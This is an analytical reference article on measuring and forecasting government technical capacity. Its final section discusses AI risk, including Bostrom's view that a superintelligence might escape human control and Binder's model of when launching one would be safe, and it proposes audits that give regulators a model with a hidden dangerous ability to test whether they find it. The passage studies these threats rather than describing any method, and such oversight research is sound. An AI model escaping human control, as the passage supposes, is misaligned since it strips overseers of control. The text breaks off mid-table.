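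These percentages are less reliable than the return rates. Nobody records how many wrongly addressed letters a country handles, so the researchers assumed the number was proportional to all the mail posted there. Output per worker therefore partly reflects how many letters people send.

The letter-return experiment can't show a trend because it ran only once, and ten letters per country would be too few even if it were repeated. If a country's true return rate is 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) = 15 percentage points, and the rate would have to change by about 36 points between two rounds to be significant at the 90% level. With 200 letters, a change of 8 points would be enough. At the original postage of 98 cents a letter, mailing them would cost under $200 per country. The bigger problem is that letter delivery is disappearing. Denmark's state-owned postal company stopped delivering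 letters at the end of 2025, and a lower Danish score after that would reflect a policy choice rather than a decline in capacity.

Auditors have run similar tests on technical regulators. In 2007 GAO investigators invented a company and obtained a real license for radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. GAO reported three more attempts in 2016, and regulators stopped two of them. These attempts are too few to establish a trend, but they show that auditors can test a regulator without asking anyone's opinion of it.

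### Asking officials and reading their records

Surveys of public servants cover things an outside test can't, such as how good managers are and whether staff plan to leave. In *Surveys of Public Servants*, a chapter of a World Bank handbook, Khurshid and Schuster found nine countries with regular government-wide surveys in 2021, compared with only the United States in 2002. The countries ask about much the same subjects but word their questions differently, so comparing a government with its own past is safer than comparing it with another government.

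Only three of the six surveys examined closely asked about competence and skills, which officials may be unable to judge anyway. The surveys are better at giving early warning. If engineers say they intend to leave, an agency may soon lose capacity even though its headcount hasn't fallen yet.

Response rates to surveys of government staff range from 96% in Colombia to 44% in the United States. If 60% of the Americans who reply say their unit has the skills it needs, they make up 26% of all staff. The true share could be anywhere from 26% to 82%, depending on what those who didn't reply think. The real error is probably much smaller, and the US government adjusts its results for nonresponse. But if unhappy staff stop replying, morale will seem to improve.

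Administrative records such as payrolls and contracts cover everyone rather than a sample. Rogger and Schuster, in *Introduction to The Government Analytics Handbook*, use the term "government analytics" for assessing how well government works from such records and staff surveys. Unlike a national index, these records can show which office is slow.

Records can also give a false picture of what a government has achieved. In 2006 Nigeria's Ministry of Water Resources received $475 million to build water infrastructure. The ministry paid out the money and officials seemed busy, but when a team from the president's office visited the sites, it couldn't find a single completed project. Measures of inputs, such as spending, would have shown a large improvement. Visiting a random sample of sites is a cheap way to check whether records are accurate.

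### The Blavatnik Index

The Blavatnik School of Government's *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration 2024* comes closer to measuring technical capacity than most international indices do, because it leaves out outcomes such as life expectancy and focuses on how central government works. It combines 82 metrics from 17 sources for 120 countries. Singapore ranks first and the United States joint ninth, though the American rank ranges from 5th for strategy and leadership to 22nd for delivering national services.

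The index can't show a trend yet, because 2024 was its first edition. Even in later editions, a country's score can change because other countries improved or declined, since each metric runs from 0 for the worst country to 1 for the best. For example, if a government answers 70% of requests on time, and the worst and best countries manage 20% and 80%, its score is (70 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.83. If the best country then improves to 100%, the government's score drops to 0.63 even though it still answers 70% on time.

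The school's index also has gaps where technical capacity matters. The school wanted to cover 20 themes but found usable worldwide data for only 16, so it had to omit four, including employee engagement. The regulation theme relies on a single source, the Rule of Law Index, which isn't designed to test whether a regulator understands software. Some of the data were four or five years old at publication. The school warns against reading much into small differences.

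### When a measure becomes a target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once a government relies on it to control people's behavior. The usual short version of Goodhart's law is that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure, because people change their behavior to improve the number.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the gaming of performance targets in England's health service, where managers could lose their jobs over missed targets. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. Some services showed a suspicious spike in arrivals at exactly eight minutes. In 2004–05, hospitals dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four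 hours according to official figures, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported being dealt with that quickly. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

But the targets probably did some good. By March 2003, according to official figures, almost no one in England was waiting over a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland and 22% in Northern Ireland, neither of which had such a regime. Some of that improvement may be false, but probably not all of it.

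Bevan and Hood recommend auditing the data and making the monitoring less predictable. Drivers may know where the speed cameras are, for example, but not which ones are switched on. *Targets, inspections, and transparency* traces the idea of random inspection back about 200 years, to Jeremy Bentham.

Choosing audit tasks at random makes it harder for a regulator to do well by preparing for only a few. Suppose a regulator has 20 important tasks and an auditor tests three each year. If the regulator knows which three, it can prepare for those and neglect the rest. If the auditor chooses at random, a regulator that has prepared for five tasks has only a (5 × 4 × 3) / (20 × 19 × 18) = 0.9% chance of having prepared for all three, so the easiest way to do well is to be good at all 20.

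Rotating the tests makes it harder to compare years, because one year's tests may be easier than another's. School examiners deal with this by secretly reusing some questions, and an auditor could reuse some exercises in the same way.

Bridges and Woolcock warn in *Measuring What Matters* that any choice of measure encourages people to neglect what it leaves out. They recommend measures that are close to the actual problem and leave room for judgment.

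### Five measures of technical capacity

The following measurements are this reference's own suggestion, not an established standard. They would apply to one agency at a time, such as an aviation regulator or an AI testing body.

| Measure | Data source | How an agency could game it | What would count as a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fill specialist posts | Personnel systems, including vacancies still open | Cancel and readvertise slow vacancies, or hire weaker people | The median falls by a quarter and stays down for two years |
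| Share of technical offers accepted | Personnel systems | Make offers only to people certain to accept | The share rises by more than its margin of error, with the same hiring standards |
| Time from an incident to a competent public explanation | Incident logs, with an outside panel to judge the explanations | Publish something quick and vague, or stop calling small failures incidents | The median falls and just as many explanations hold up a year later |
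| Agreement with independent experts on the same system | Second reviews of randomly chosen systems | Pick friendly experts or easy systems | Agreement beyond chance rises and the agency misses fewer serious problems |
| Results of unannounced exercises | Records kept by an outside auditor | Leak the date or make the exercises easier | The agency catches more planted flaws of the same difficulty |

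A change of the same size in the opposite direction would count as a fall.

The hiring measures are the easiest to collect, because personnel systems already hold most of the data. Time to hire must include posts that are still vacant. If an agency fills four of ten vacancies in 60 days and the other six are still open after 300, the average for filled posts is 60 days, but the median for all ten is over 300. Time to hire and the offer acceptance rate also depend on the job market. Engineers accept more government offers when technology companies are laying people off, so the agency should compare its results with those of other employers. Small agencies will have wide margins of error. With 50 offers a year and 60% accepted, a change of less than 16 points in the acceptance rate could easily be chance.

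If we measure how quickly an agency explains a failure, someone outside the agency needs to judge the explanation. A fast answer can be inadequate, as the FAA's advice to pilots was after the first 737 MAX crash. In November 2026 the FAA published an early account of its network failure within a week. Whether that was competent depends on how well the account matches the findings of the final investigation.

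Agreement with experts needs a correction for luck, because two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a regulator and an expert team each approve 90% of systems, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 88%, Cohen's kappa (κ) is 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33, only a third of the way from chance (0) to perfect agreement (1). The experts should work without seeing the regulator's conclusions, though both could still miss the same flaw.

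Unannounced exercises are probably the best of the five measurements, because the auditor knows the right answer in advance. An auditor could put a known error in a safety application, or give an AI institute a model with a hidden dangerous ability, and see whether the staff find it. But the exercises take up the time of specialists who are in short supply.

We could reasonably call a trend real if at least two of the five measures moved the same way by more than their margins of error and none moved the other way. If nothing had changed and the measures were independent, two or more would show a rise at the 90% level only about 2% of the time. Because both hiring measures follow the job market, they aren't independent, so at least one of the measures that moved should be expert agreement or unannounced exercises.

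## What drives state capacity, and can its course be forecast?

A forecaster who knows an agency's plans can often predict its staff and budget a year or two ahead better than someone who assumes no change, but that assumption is very hard to beat over five or ten years. A trend is worth extending only if its cause is likely to last, so a good forecast has to start with why capacity rises and falls.

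### Rules that pile up

Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the nonprofit Code for America, blames much of the US government's trouble with technology on rules that build up over decades. In *Recoding America* (2023), Pahlka describes trying to help California's unemployment office when claims overwhelmed it in 2020. One claims processor with 17 years in the job kept apologizing for being "the new guy", because the rules took so long to learn. The office hired thousands of people to clear the backlog, but they couldn't handle difficult claims, and training them took time from the staff who could.

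Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, makes a legal version of this argument. Bagley thinks strict procedures do less to make agencies legitimate and prevent capture by interest groups than administrative lawyers tend to assume, and may even make both problems worse. In a Notice & Comment blog post about the article, also titled *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley notes that Republicans have pushed bills to add procedure, knowing that it would hamper agencies. Many liberals who want an active government also defend strict procedure, though the Niskanen Center reports that some, including Pahlka, now accept Bagley's argument.

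If Pahlka and Bagley are right, capacity should erode slowly in ordinary years. A new rule is usually written in response to a past scandal and has defenders, while nobody has the job of removing old rules. But governments can also cut procedure quickly. Full federal environmental reviews completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and in 2023 Congress set a two-year limit, which agencies can extend. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has rewritten several of its licensing rules since 2025. A twenty-year forecast that only extended the slow accumulation of rules would miss changes like these.

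Less procedure isn't always better. Boeing never told the FAA about an alarming 737 MAX simulator test because no rule required it to. Most evidence for the procedural explanation comes from individual cases, so it is hard to tell how much of any overall decline procedure accounts for.

### When is expertise worth acquiring?

Political control could reduce capacity by making expertise a bad investment for officials. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, built a mathematical model of this with a legislature and an official. Some officials are "zealots", who care about policy as well as pay, and the rest are "slackers", who care only about pay. The legislature can't tell which is which. The game has two periods:

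1. The legislature decides how much discretion, D, to give the official, who can then choose any policy x between −D and D.
2. The official decides whether to pay a cost, c, to become an expert.
3. Circumstances outside anyone's control, ω, affect the outcome, which is x + ω. An expert learns ω before choosing x and can correct for it, but a nonexpert has to guess.
4. The official decides whether to stay for the second period. A private job pays w, which is more than the government salary, r. An official who wants to stay keeps the job with probability p.
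5. The legislature sets the discretion for the second period, knowing whether the official became an expert. If the official has left, a new one starts again from the first step.

The legislature wants the outcome to be as close as possible to zero, while a zealot wants it close to some other value. Slackers never become experts, because they would pay the cost and get nothing for it, and they always leave for the better-paid job. Zealots do become experts if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Rearranged slightly, Gailmard and Patty's condition is:

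A + p × [G − (w − r)] > c

- A is what expertise is worth to a zealot in the first period.
- G is what a zealot gains in the second period by staying on with more discretion, instead of leaving policy to a replacement.
- w − r is the pay gap.

Suppose, for illustration, that A is 7, G is 6, the pay gap is 1 and the cost is 11. The condition becomes 7 + 5p > 11, so a zealot will become an expert only if the chance of keeping the job is above 80%. If the pay gap rises to 2, the condition becomes 7 + 4p > 11, and even a guaranteed job isn't quite enough. Job security and pay can therefore partly substitute for each other, and an agency that cuts both may suddenly find that nobody becomes an expert.

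The model has two possible results. In "politicized competence", zealots become experts and stay, and the legislature accepts that policy will drift somewhat toward what they want. In "clerkship", nobody becomes an expert, everyone leaves after one period and the legislature gives officials no discretion. The model has no equilibrium with neutral experts who faithfully carry out the legislature's wishes, because officials without views of their own have no reason to learn. Clerkship can be the better choice when policy is simple, but expertise is most valuable when ω is very uncertain, as it is with a complex technology.

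Gailmard and Patty's model covers expertise that is worth more inside government than outside it, such as knowing how the FAA certifies aircraft. It applies less to general machine-learning skills, which private employers also reward. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found in a related model that the best pay and promotion rules are quite different for agencies whose expertise has little value in the private sector. Job security also takes away one way of motivating people who aren't working hard, a drawback that Gailmard and Patty mostly leave out.

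Surveys give the model some support. Richardson surveyed federal executives and found that those who thought their agency was politicized were more likely to leave and less likely to build expertise. But executives who disagreed with their political appointees were also more likely to see politicization, so the disagreement itself may explain both results. Moynihan's *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity* reviews this research and adds that politicization discourages staff from reporting unwelcome facts.

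Political appointment doesn't always drive out experts. *Personnel Is Policy*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes how politicians filled the nineteenth-century Post Office with loyalists but expected an expert to run the Steamboat Inspection Service. One head of the service, Uhler, reportedly didn't know he was being considered for the job until he was offered it. Piper argues in *Expertise replaced* that fewer of the people now leading American health and science agencies have relevant expertise, but admits it isn't yet clear how severe the consequences will be.

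A fall in p could outlast the government that caused it. In April 2025 OPM proposed removing most protections against dismissal from about 50,000 policy-related posts, or 2% of the federal workforce. A later president could restore the protections but couldn't promise that the next one would keep them, so an official deciding whether to spend years learning a specialty would still have to consider the risk of losing them again. In *Trump has polarized how the public views politicization*, Moynihan says he thinks the damage has become much harder to repair because voters now divide along party lines on whether politicization is bad.

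The pay gap for highly educated federal staff moves more slowly, so it will probably still be large in five years. Outsourcing may also persist, because an agency that gives its most interesting engineering work to contractors becomes less attractive to engineers and then needs more contractors. The higher road costs in American states that rely on consultants are consistent with this account, but they don't show which came first.

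### One reform, two results

The Pendleton Act of 1883 provides the best evidence on whether a reform can raise capacity. Before it, the party that won the presidency gave federal jobs to its supporters, who then paid the party part of their salaries. The Act banned these payments and introduced competitive exams for some jobs, beginning with those in post offices and customs districts that had at least 50 employees.

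Two research teams compared how reformed and unreformed offices changed over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influenced all offices equally. The results could still be misleading if large offices were already improving faster than small ones before the reform, but both teams found that the two groups had followed similar paths until then.

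Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, studied mail delivery. Clerks on the mail trains recorded how often each city's post office misdirected letters. They worked for a separate branch of the postal service, so the local offices couldn't hide their mistakes. Moreira and Pérez (2021), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, studied the customs service, which collected more than half of federal revenue. They measured how much revenue each district raised per dollar it spent.

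| | Post offices (Aneja and Xu) | Customs (Moreira and Pérez) |
|---|---|---|
| Reformed offices | 23 large cities in 1883, 556 more in 1893 | 11 districts in 1883 |
| New hires | No significant change | In jobs with exams, 9 points more likely to come from a professional occupation |
| Turnover | Fell, especially around presidential elections | Fell 27%, mostly when the presidency changed parties |
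| Performance | 15–20% fewer delivery errors | No significant change in revenue per dollar spent |

The post offices also handled 8–10% more mail per carrier. Better recruits can't explain much of this, because half the staff at the average reformed office were still patronage appointees five years later. Errors fell most in election years, when the old system would have replaced many of the staff. In the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), Xu said lower turnover seemed to be the main cause.

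The customs districts got better-qualified recruits and kept their staff longer, yet Moreira and Pérez found no clear gain in results. One reason is that managers got around the reform. Customs jobs paying less than $900 a year didn't require an exam, and the share of staff in these jobs nearly doubled. The politically appointed district heads were exempt too. In the published version of their study, Moreira and Pérez (2024) say this incomplete reach is the key reason the reform only partly succeeded. The post offices had no such exemptions for clerks and carriers.

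The two studies' results on performance conflict less than they seem. The customs estimates are imprecise because only 11 districts were reformed, and Moreira and Pérez could rule out only revenue increases above 21% and expense cuts above 17%. Aneja and Xu point out that their own estimate lies within the customs study's margin of error. Revenue per dollar spent is also a narrow measure, since a district might have cleared imports faster without collecting more money.

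The disagreement about recruits may stem partly from different data. Aneja and Xu looked at traits such as age, birthplace and literacy, while Moreira and Pérez looked at previous occupations. Moreira and Pérez note that over 90% of adults aged 20 to 50 could read and write, so literacy would be a weak measure of who was better qualified.

The teams also describe the Act differently. Aneja and Xu say it protected staff from political removal. Moreira and Pérez say it gave no tenure, but gave politicians less reason to fire people because they could no longer give the vacancy to a friend. Gailmard and Patty likewise credit later executive orders, rather than the Act, with making jobs secure. Either way, staff stayed longer in both organizations, which is equivalent to a rise in p.

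The reform spread slowly. It initially covered 14,000 of 133,000 federal employees, and the number of patronage jobs grew until 1901, according to a book on Theodore Roosevelt cited by Government Executive (2022). A prediction in 1883 that patronage would continue would therefore have seemed right for nearly twenty years. By 1921 the reform covered 80% of the civilian workforce.

### Wealth, schooling and crises

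Richer and better-educated countries tend to have more capable governments. In *Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity*, Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues found that three measures predict well a country's average score on the Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI): income per person, the share of people with higher education, and the gap in schooling between men and women. They make no claim about which causes which. Growth can pay for better officials, who can in turn help the economy grow.

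Income and education change slowly and usually rise, so their growth is a good reason to expect state capacity to improve gradually in poor countries. They are much less useful for forecasting it in rich ones. American incomes and education levels rose between 2010 and 2023, while the country's Government Effectiveness score fell.

Crises can produce much faster gains. In 1881 a man who felt he was owed a federal job assassinated President Garfield, which helped reformers pass the Pendleton Act. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and in 1958 Congress created the agency that became the FAA.

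These cases make crises seem more likely to produce new agencies than they are, because people remember the disasters that led to new agencies better than the ones that led to nothing. In most of these cases, reformers had also been pushing for change for years before the disaster. A forecaster might reasonably expect a serious AI accident to lead to a stronger regulator, but has no good way to predict when such an accident will happen or whether the regulator would be competent.

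### How much of a change survives?

A country's past economic growth is a weak guide to its future growth, although forecasters often assume that a country that has done unusually well will continue to do so. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) examined growth in up to 142 countries. The correlation between a country's growth in one decade and the next was between 0.24 and 0.36, so past growth explained at most 13% of the differences in growth a decade later. With two decades in between, the correlation was 0.15 or lower.

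This is regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary values to follow unusual ones. In Pritchett and Summers's simplest calculations, about 0.2 to 0.4 of a country's lead or lag in growth carries over to the next decade. With a figure of 0.3, a country growing 4 percentage points faster than average in one decade would be expected to grow only about 1.2 points faster in the next. They used this to argue that forecasts for China and India were too optimistic. China's growth has since slowed, as they expected, from over 7% a year to about 5%, which is still well above the world average.

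Governance scores last much longer than growth rates because they measure a level rather than a rate of change. An entry on Encyclopedia.pub finds strong persistence in WGI scores and in the ranking of regions. Denmark will almost certainly have a more capable government than Somalia in ten years, but this persistence doesn't mean that a country whose score has just risen will keep improving.

The closest equivalent to Pritchett and Summers's test would be to check whether countries that improved in one decade also improved in the next. Errors in the scores make this difficult. If a country's true level never changes and each score has an independent error, a score that is too high by chance creates an apparent rise followed by an apparent fall. Successive changes would then have a correlation of −0.5. Only about 7% of ten-year WGI changes are statistically significant, so most countries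 have no measurable trend to extrapolate.

Using data from the 1970s to 2010, Savoia and Sen's *Do We See Convergence in Institutions?* (2016) found that countries that began with poor legal and administrative institutions slowly caught up with the others, though this seems to have been temporary. Pritchett himself, with Andrews and Woolcock, has made the opposite kind of forecast by extending recent trends in state capability to the end of the century. This makes sense only if those trends last much longer than growth rates do.

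For any measure with a normal level, a simple forecast is:

expected deviation after *t* years = today's deviation × s^*t*

Here s is the share of the deviation that survives each year. If s is 90%, then 0.9^5 = 59% remains after five years and 0.9^10 = 35% after ten. Half is gone in about six and a half years. If the change is instead a permanent step down, all of it remains. After one year, 90% remains in the first case and 100% in the second, so a forecaster with only that year's data could easily mistake one for the other.

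Even much later, WGI scores could not show whether a fall was fading or permanent. The American score fell by 0.33 between 2010 and 2023. If a fall of that size faded at 10% a year, 0.19 would remain after five years and 0.12 after ten. The difference from a permanent fall would be only 0.14 and then 0.21, both within the margin of error. Staff records would show a recovery more clearly, because a 12% shortfall in staff that faded at the same rate would shrink to about 7% in five years, a change that any headcount would show.

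Headcounts may recover before expertise does. The scientists and other PhDs who left the US government in 2025 had served for about ten and a half years on average. Even if agencies had replaced them all immediately and none of the replacements left, the replacements would need ten and a half years to match their total experience. This is only a rough guide, because replacements might learn faster or bring useful skills from elsewhere, but it suggests that a temporary cut can have effects for a decade.

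### What a forecaster can know in advance

Some parts of the future are already fairly settled:

- *Retirements.* Personnel agencies know the age and service of their staff, so they can estimate how many will become eligible to retire. They know less about when people will actually go, as the wave of early departures in 2025 showed.
- *Training times.* An agency that needs three years to train an inspector can't have many more trained inspectors next year, whatever its budget.
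- *Money and contracts.* Once a legislature has passed a budget, next year's spending is fairly predictable. Engineers who join the US Tech Force in 2026 will finish their two-year terms in 2028.
- *Differences between countries.* These usually change much more slowly than any single agency does.

Scandals and wars are much harder to predict, and so is the effect of AI on officials' work. Election dates are known, but their results aren't. The next US president takes office in January 2029. A forecast of federal staffing for 2028 therefore depends mostly on one administration's plans, while a forecast for 2030 also has to allow for a new president with different aims. The range of possible outcomes should widen sharply at each change of president instead of evenly from year to year.

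### How well have published forecasts done?

Published forecasts of government capacity are rare, and forecasters seldom compare them with a prediction of no change. Without that comparison, a forecast's error could be small just because capacity hardly changes.

Andrijevic and colleagues used data for 173 countries from 1995 to 2015 to project WGI scores to 2100. In their most pessimistic scenario, 30% of the world's population still lives in weakly governed countries in 2050, while in the most optimistic one hardly anyone does. Each scenario assumes a path for income and education, and the projections show what that path would imply for governance. Scores for rich countries such as Germany and Japan barely change in any scenario. Andrijevic (2023) warned that the scenarios weren't designed to capture rapid political deterioration, such as during a war, so the projections could be too optimistic.

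*Forecasting Political Stability in GCC Countries* (2024) fitted a model to political stability scores for six Gulf states up to 2018, predicted the next five years, and checked the predictions against later data. Based on the errors, it rated the predictions "good" for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and "reasonable" for Bahrain, Oman and Kuwait. But political stability isn't the same as state capacity, and these ratings don't show whether repeating each state's 2018 score would have been just as accurate.

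A stricter test comes from *That Time of the Year Again* (2026), which models governments' decisions to revise public pay. Using other countries' data to predict a country's decisions, the model beat constant probabilities in six of nine countries. But on 194 years held back from countries' own records, it did worse than a simple method that used how often each country had made each kind of decision in its other years. The model's total log score was −224.9, compared with −189.1 for the simple method. (The log score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities given to what actually happened, so closer to zero is better.) The model typically gave the actual decision a probability of about 31%, compared with 38% for the simple method. Most of the loss came from a few years in which a government made a decision that the model had given a probability near zero.

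Official workforce projections can also be badly wrong. In December 2015 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that federal employment, including the Postal Service, would fall from about 2.7 million in 2014 to about 2.3 million in 2024. It rose to about 3 million. A prediction of no change would have been wrong by about 0.3 million, less than half the bureau's error.

Governments' timetables are also a kind of forecast, and they are often optimistic. Parts of the EU's AI law fell behind schedule, for example, though the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on time. Predictions by people who control the result can be very accurate. For example, the head of the US Office of Personnel Management predicted the number of federal staff who left in 2025 to within 6%.

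### Predicting 2026 from 2015 or 2023

A forecaster who had assumed no change would have got some things about 2026 right and missed others completely:

| Question about 2026 | No change since 2015 | No change since early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How many civilian staff does the US government have? | Within about 2% | Too high by roughly a tenth |
| Do the costliest US weapons exceed their original estimates? | Right | Right |
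| How long does the NRC take to review an advanced reactor? | Too long | Too long |
| How many technical staff do Western governments have for testing advanced AI? | Far too low | Far too low |

The older staffing forecast was more accurate than the newer one by luck. The US government had about 2.07 million civilian employees in September 2015. The number then rose by over 200,000 and fell back, so the forecast was right about 2026 but wrong about most of the years in between.

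A well-informed forecaster could have anticipated some of these changes. In 2015 the FAA was already handing more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, so a forecaster might have worried about the agency but probably would not have predicted two crashes. In 2023, once Britain had announced its taskforce, a forecaster could have expected some growth in AI oversight. Predicting the federal job losses would have required guessing who would win the 2024 election and how aggressively the new administration would cut. It was easy to predict a fall by February 2025, when a hiring freeze and a resignation offer were in place.

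A forecast based on known plans can therefore be more accurate than a forecast of "no change" for about one or two years, mainly for staff, budgets and legal powers. Between about two and ten years, "no change" is the better starting point. A forecaster should expect a partial return to normal only if there is a specific reason to think the cause was temporary, such as a hiring freeze with an end date. Beyond ten years, income and education may help to predict which poor countries will improve, but no test described here shows that they predict better than "no change" for countries that are already rich.

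A forecast of no change should also come with a wide margin of error. Suppose an agency's capacity typically changes by 3% a year, in an unpredictable direction, and each change is permanent. The forecast's typical error grows with the square root of time, so it would be 3% × √10 = 9.5% after ten years. But this assumes that changes are mostly small. The US federal workforce has just fallen by 12% in two years, which would have a chance of only about one in 400 under a bell curve with the same 3% figure. A forecaster who estimated the risks from ordinary years would have been far too confident.

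Forecasting capacity relative to demand is harder still, because it also requires a forecast of the technology.

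## What does the trend imply for when transformative AI should arrive?

The trend in state capacity isn't enough to determine when transformative AI should arrive. In a simple model, rising capacity makes waiting more worthwhile. But a moderate decline can lengthen the best delay, and only a steep, lasting decline removes the case for any delay. The answer also depends heavily on whether we count future generations. Building capacity now is safer than choosing a date because it would help whenever AI arrives.

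### Is slower growth good news?

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, thought slower economic growth would probably be good news. He expected AI safety to need a long series of insights, each building on the last, so extra researchers wouldn't speed it up much. He thought building a powerful but unsafe AI would be easier to divide among many people and easier to achieve with brute computing power. A richer world has more researchers and computers, which would help the dangerous work more than the safety work. He didn't propose slowing the economy, because he believed anyone who tried would have very little effect.

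Katja Grace, who also studies the future of AI, replied that he had the direction wrong. If the population stays the same, economic growth means each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with better tools and fewer chores can follow a chain of insights further before retiring and leaving a successor to start again. Growth would then help most with work that is hard to divide among people.

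Paul Christiano, who later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, thought the effect Yudkowsky described was tiny. If everything sped up equally, nothing important would change, so the effect depends on what doesn't speed up. People age at the same rate however fast the economy grows, and wars and accidents probably don't become proportionally more frequent. Most of what people do on purpose does speed up, including education and attempts to improve how governments make decisions. A faster-growing world would therefore reach advanced AI after fewer wars and with more of people's goals achieved.

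Yudkowsky asked whether the world would have been better or worse prepared for AI if it had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003. The answer depends on whether preparation takes time or takes wealth and technology.

State capacity could rise with time or with wealth. Suppose advanced AI requires an economy twice the size of today's, which takes about 18 years at 4% growth and 70 years at 1%. If capacity rises 1% a year regardless of the economy, it will be 19% higher when AI arrives in the fast-growing world and 100% higher in the slow one, which supports Yudkowsky's case for slower growth. If capacity rises only because countries get richer, it will be the same in both worlds when AI arrives, but the slow one will have spent 52 more years exposed to war and other dangers.

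The American record doesn't fit either assumption well, since the country has become richer since 2010 without its Government Effectiveness score improving.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* gives a different reason to favor growth. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth raises the risk at first, but it shortens the period when the world is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing that. Growth may still not be enough to avert catastrophe if a bigger economy creates much more risk and research has rapidly diminishing returns.

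This argument also depends on governments being able and willing to turn money into safety. The budget of the American AI testing center hardly changed while private investment in AI more than doubled, so more wealth doesn't automatically lead to more spending on oversight.

### Faster computers or better institutions

Chapter 14 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks, which build up as long as the world stays vulnerable, from step risks, which come with a particular change. Nuclear war is a state risk because every extra year adds to the chance of one. The chance that the first superintelligent AI escapes human control is a step risk, and waiting reduces it only if people use the time to prepare. Someone who worries mainly about state risks should therefore want faster progress, while someone who worries mainly about step risks should usually want more time.

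Bostrom thought the step risk from AI was the bigger problem, so he was wary of faster computer hardware. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to part of the chapter for an online reading group, summarizes his reasons. Faster hardware makes AI arrive sooner and lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built. It also gives small projects, which may be less careful, a better chance of succeeding.

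Better institutions can help people prepare for AI without making it arrive sooner. Bostrom's book gives this as another reason to prefer a later date, because good trends in human affairs, such as countries learning to cooperate, would have longer to continue. He adds that the strength of this reason depends on how optimistic one is about those trends. For state capacity in the leading Western countries, measurements since about 2016 give little reason for optimism.

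The reading-group guide also includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Nobody has seen any sign of alien civilizations, so something seems to stop them from spreading through space. A hostile AI probably isn't the explanation, because it would spread too. Other dangers may therefore be greater than Bostrom assumed, which would make waiting riskier. This is fairly weak evidence, since we may already have passed the obstacle, for example if life hardly ever begins.

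Better government could also make transformative AI arrive sooner. *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, a 2022 essay, considers what happens as governments gradually get better at policy. Its examples are admitting more skilled immigrants, allowing more housing around San Francisco and building plenty of power plants. These policies are sensible by ordinary standards, but all of them would speed up AI research. If governments learn to do these things before they learn to oversee AI, their growing competence would make the world more dangerous before it made it safer.

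The essay lists several replies: AI may arrive before such policies have any effect, economic stagnation could itself be dangerous, and a society that can get housing and energy right may well handle AI competently too. The author finds these replies underwhelming, even together, but dislikes the conclusion.

Recent American experience fits the essay's worry fairly well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has sped up its reviews of new reactors, some of which could eventually power data centers, while the government's AI testing center has stayed small. Britain has done nearly the opposite, building a strong AI testing institute while its flagship railway went far over budget. Governments may therefore improve in either the dangerous order or the safe one.

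### When the danger of waiting equals the gain

In 2021 Damon Binder published a model of the trade-off between state and step risks. Bostrom (2026) calls it "minimalist" in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the model, humanity can launch a superintelligent AI whenever it likes. The launch causes extinction with probability P, the transition risk. Otherwise the future goes very well, and the AI protects humanity from other dangers. Each year before the launch, some other catastrophe ends everything with probability m, the background hazard. The aim is to maximize the chance of reaching the good future.

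The chance of surviving until year *t* is e^(−mt), so the chance that all goes well with a launch in that year is:

W(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t))

Suppose the transition risk falls at a rate r a year, so that P(t) = P(0) × e^(−rt). Waiting one more year lowers the transition risk by about r × P. The cost of waiting is the chance m of another catastrophe, which makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is m × (1 − P). The best moment comes when the gain and the cost are equal:

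r × P = m × (1 − P), which gives P = m / (m + r)

If r is 10% and m is 0.1%, humanity should wait until the transition risk has fallen to 0.1 / 10.1, or about 1%. If the risk is already lower than that, it should launch at once. The length of the best delay is:

t = (1 / r) × ln[P(0) × (m + r) / m]

A government that cares mostly about its own survival would use a larger m, since it could fall in a war that humanity would survive. With m at 1% and r still at 10%, it would accept a transition risk of 9%. Binder worried that publishing a safety technique could therefore do harm by lowering the risk enough to tempt such a government but not enough to make a launch wise. But without the technique, the same government would still have launched once the risk fell to 9%, so publishing makes things worse only if someone would have stopped that later launch or made a safer one first.

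### Adding state capacity

Binder's r includes everything that makes the transition safer as time passes. The following extension is this reference's own, and splits r into two parts:

r = s + k × g

- s is the rate at which technical safety research alone reduces the transition risk.
- g is the yearly growth in governments' capacity relative to demand.
- k is how much the risk falls, in percent, when that capacity rises by 1%.

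Suppose the transition risk starts at 20%, the background hazard is 0.1%, s is 3% and k is 0.5. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured k.

| Yearly change in capacity | r | Transition risk at the best moment | Best delay | Chance that all goes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4% | 5% | 2.0% | 46 years | 93.6% |
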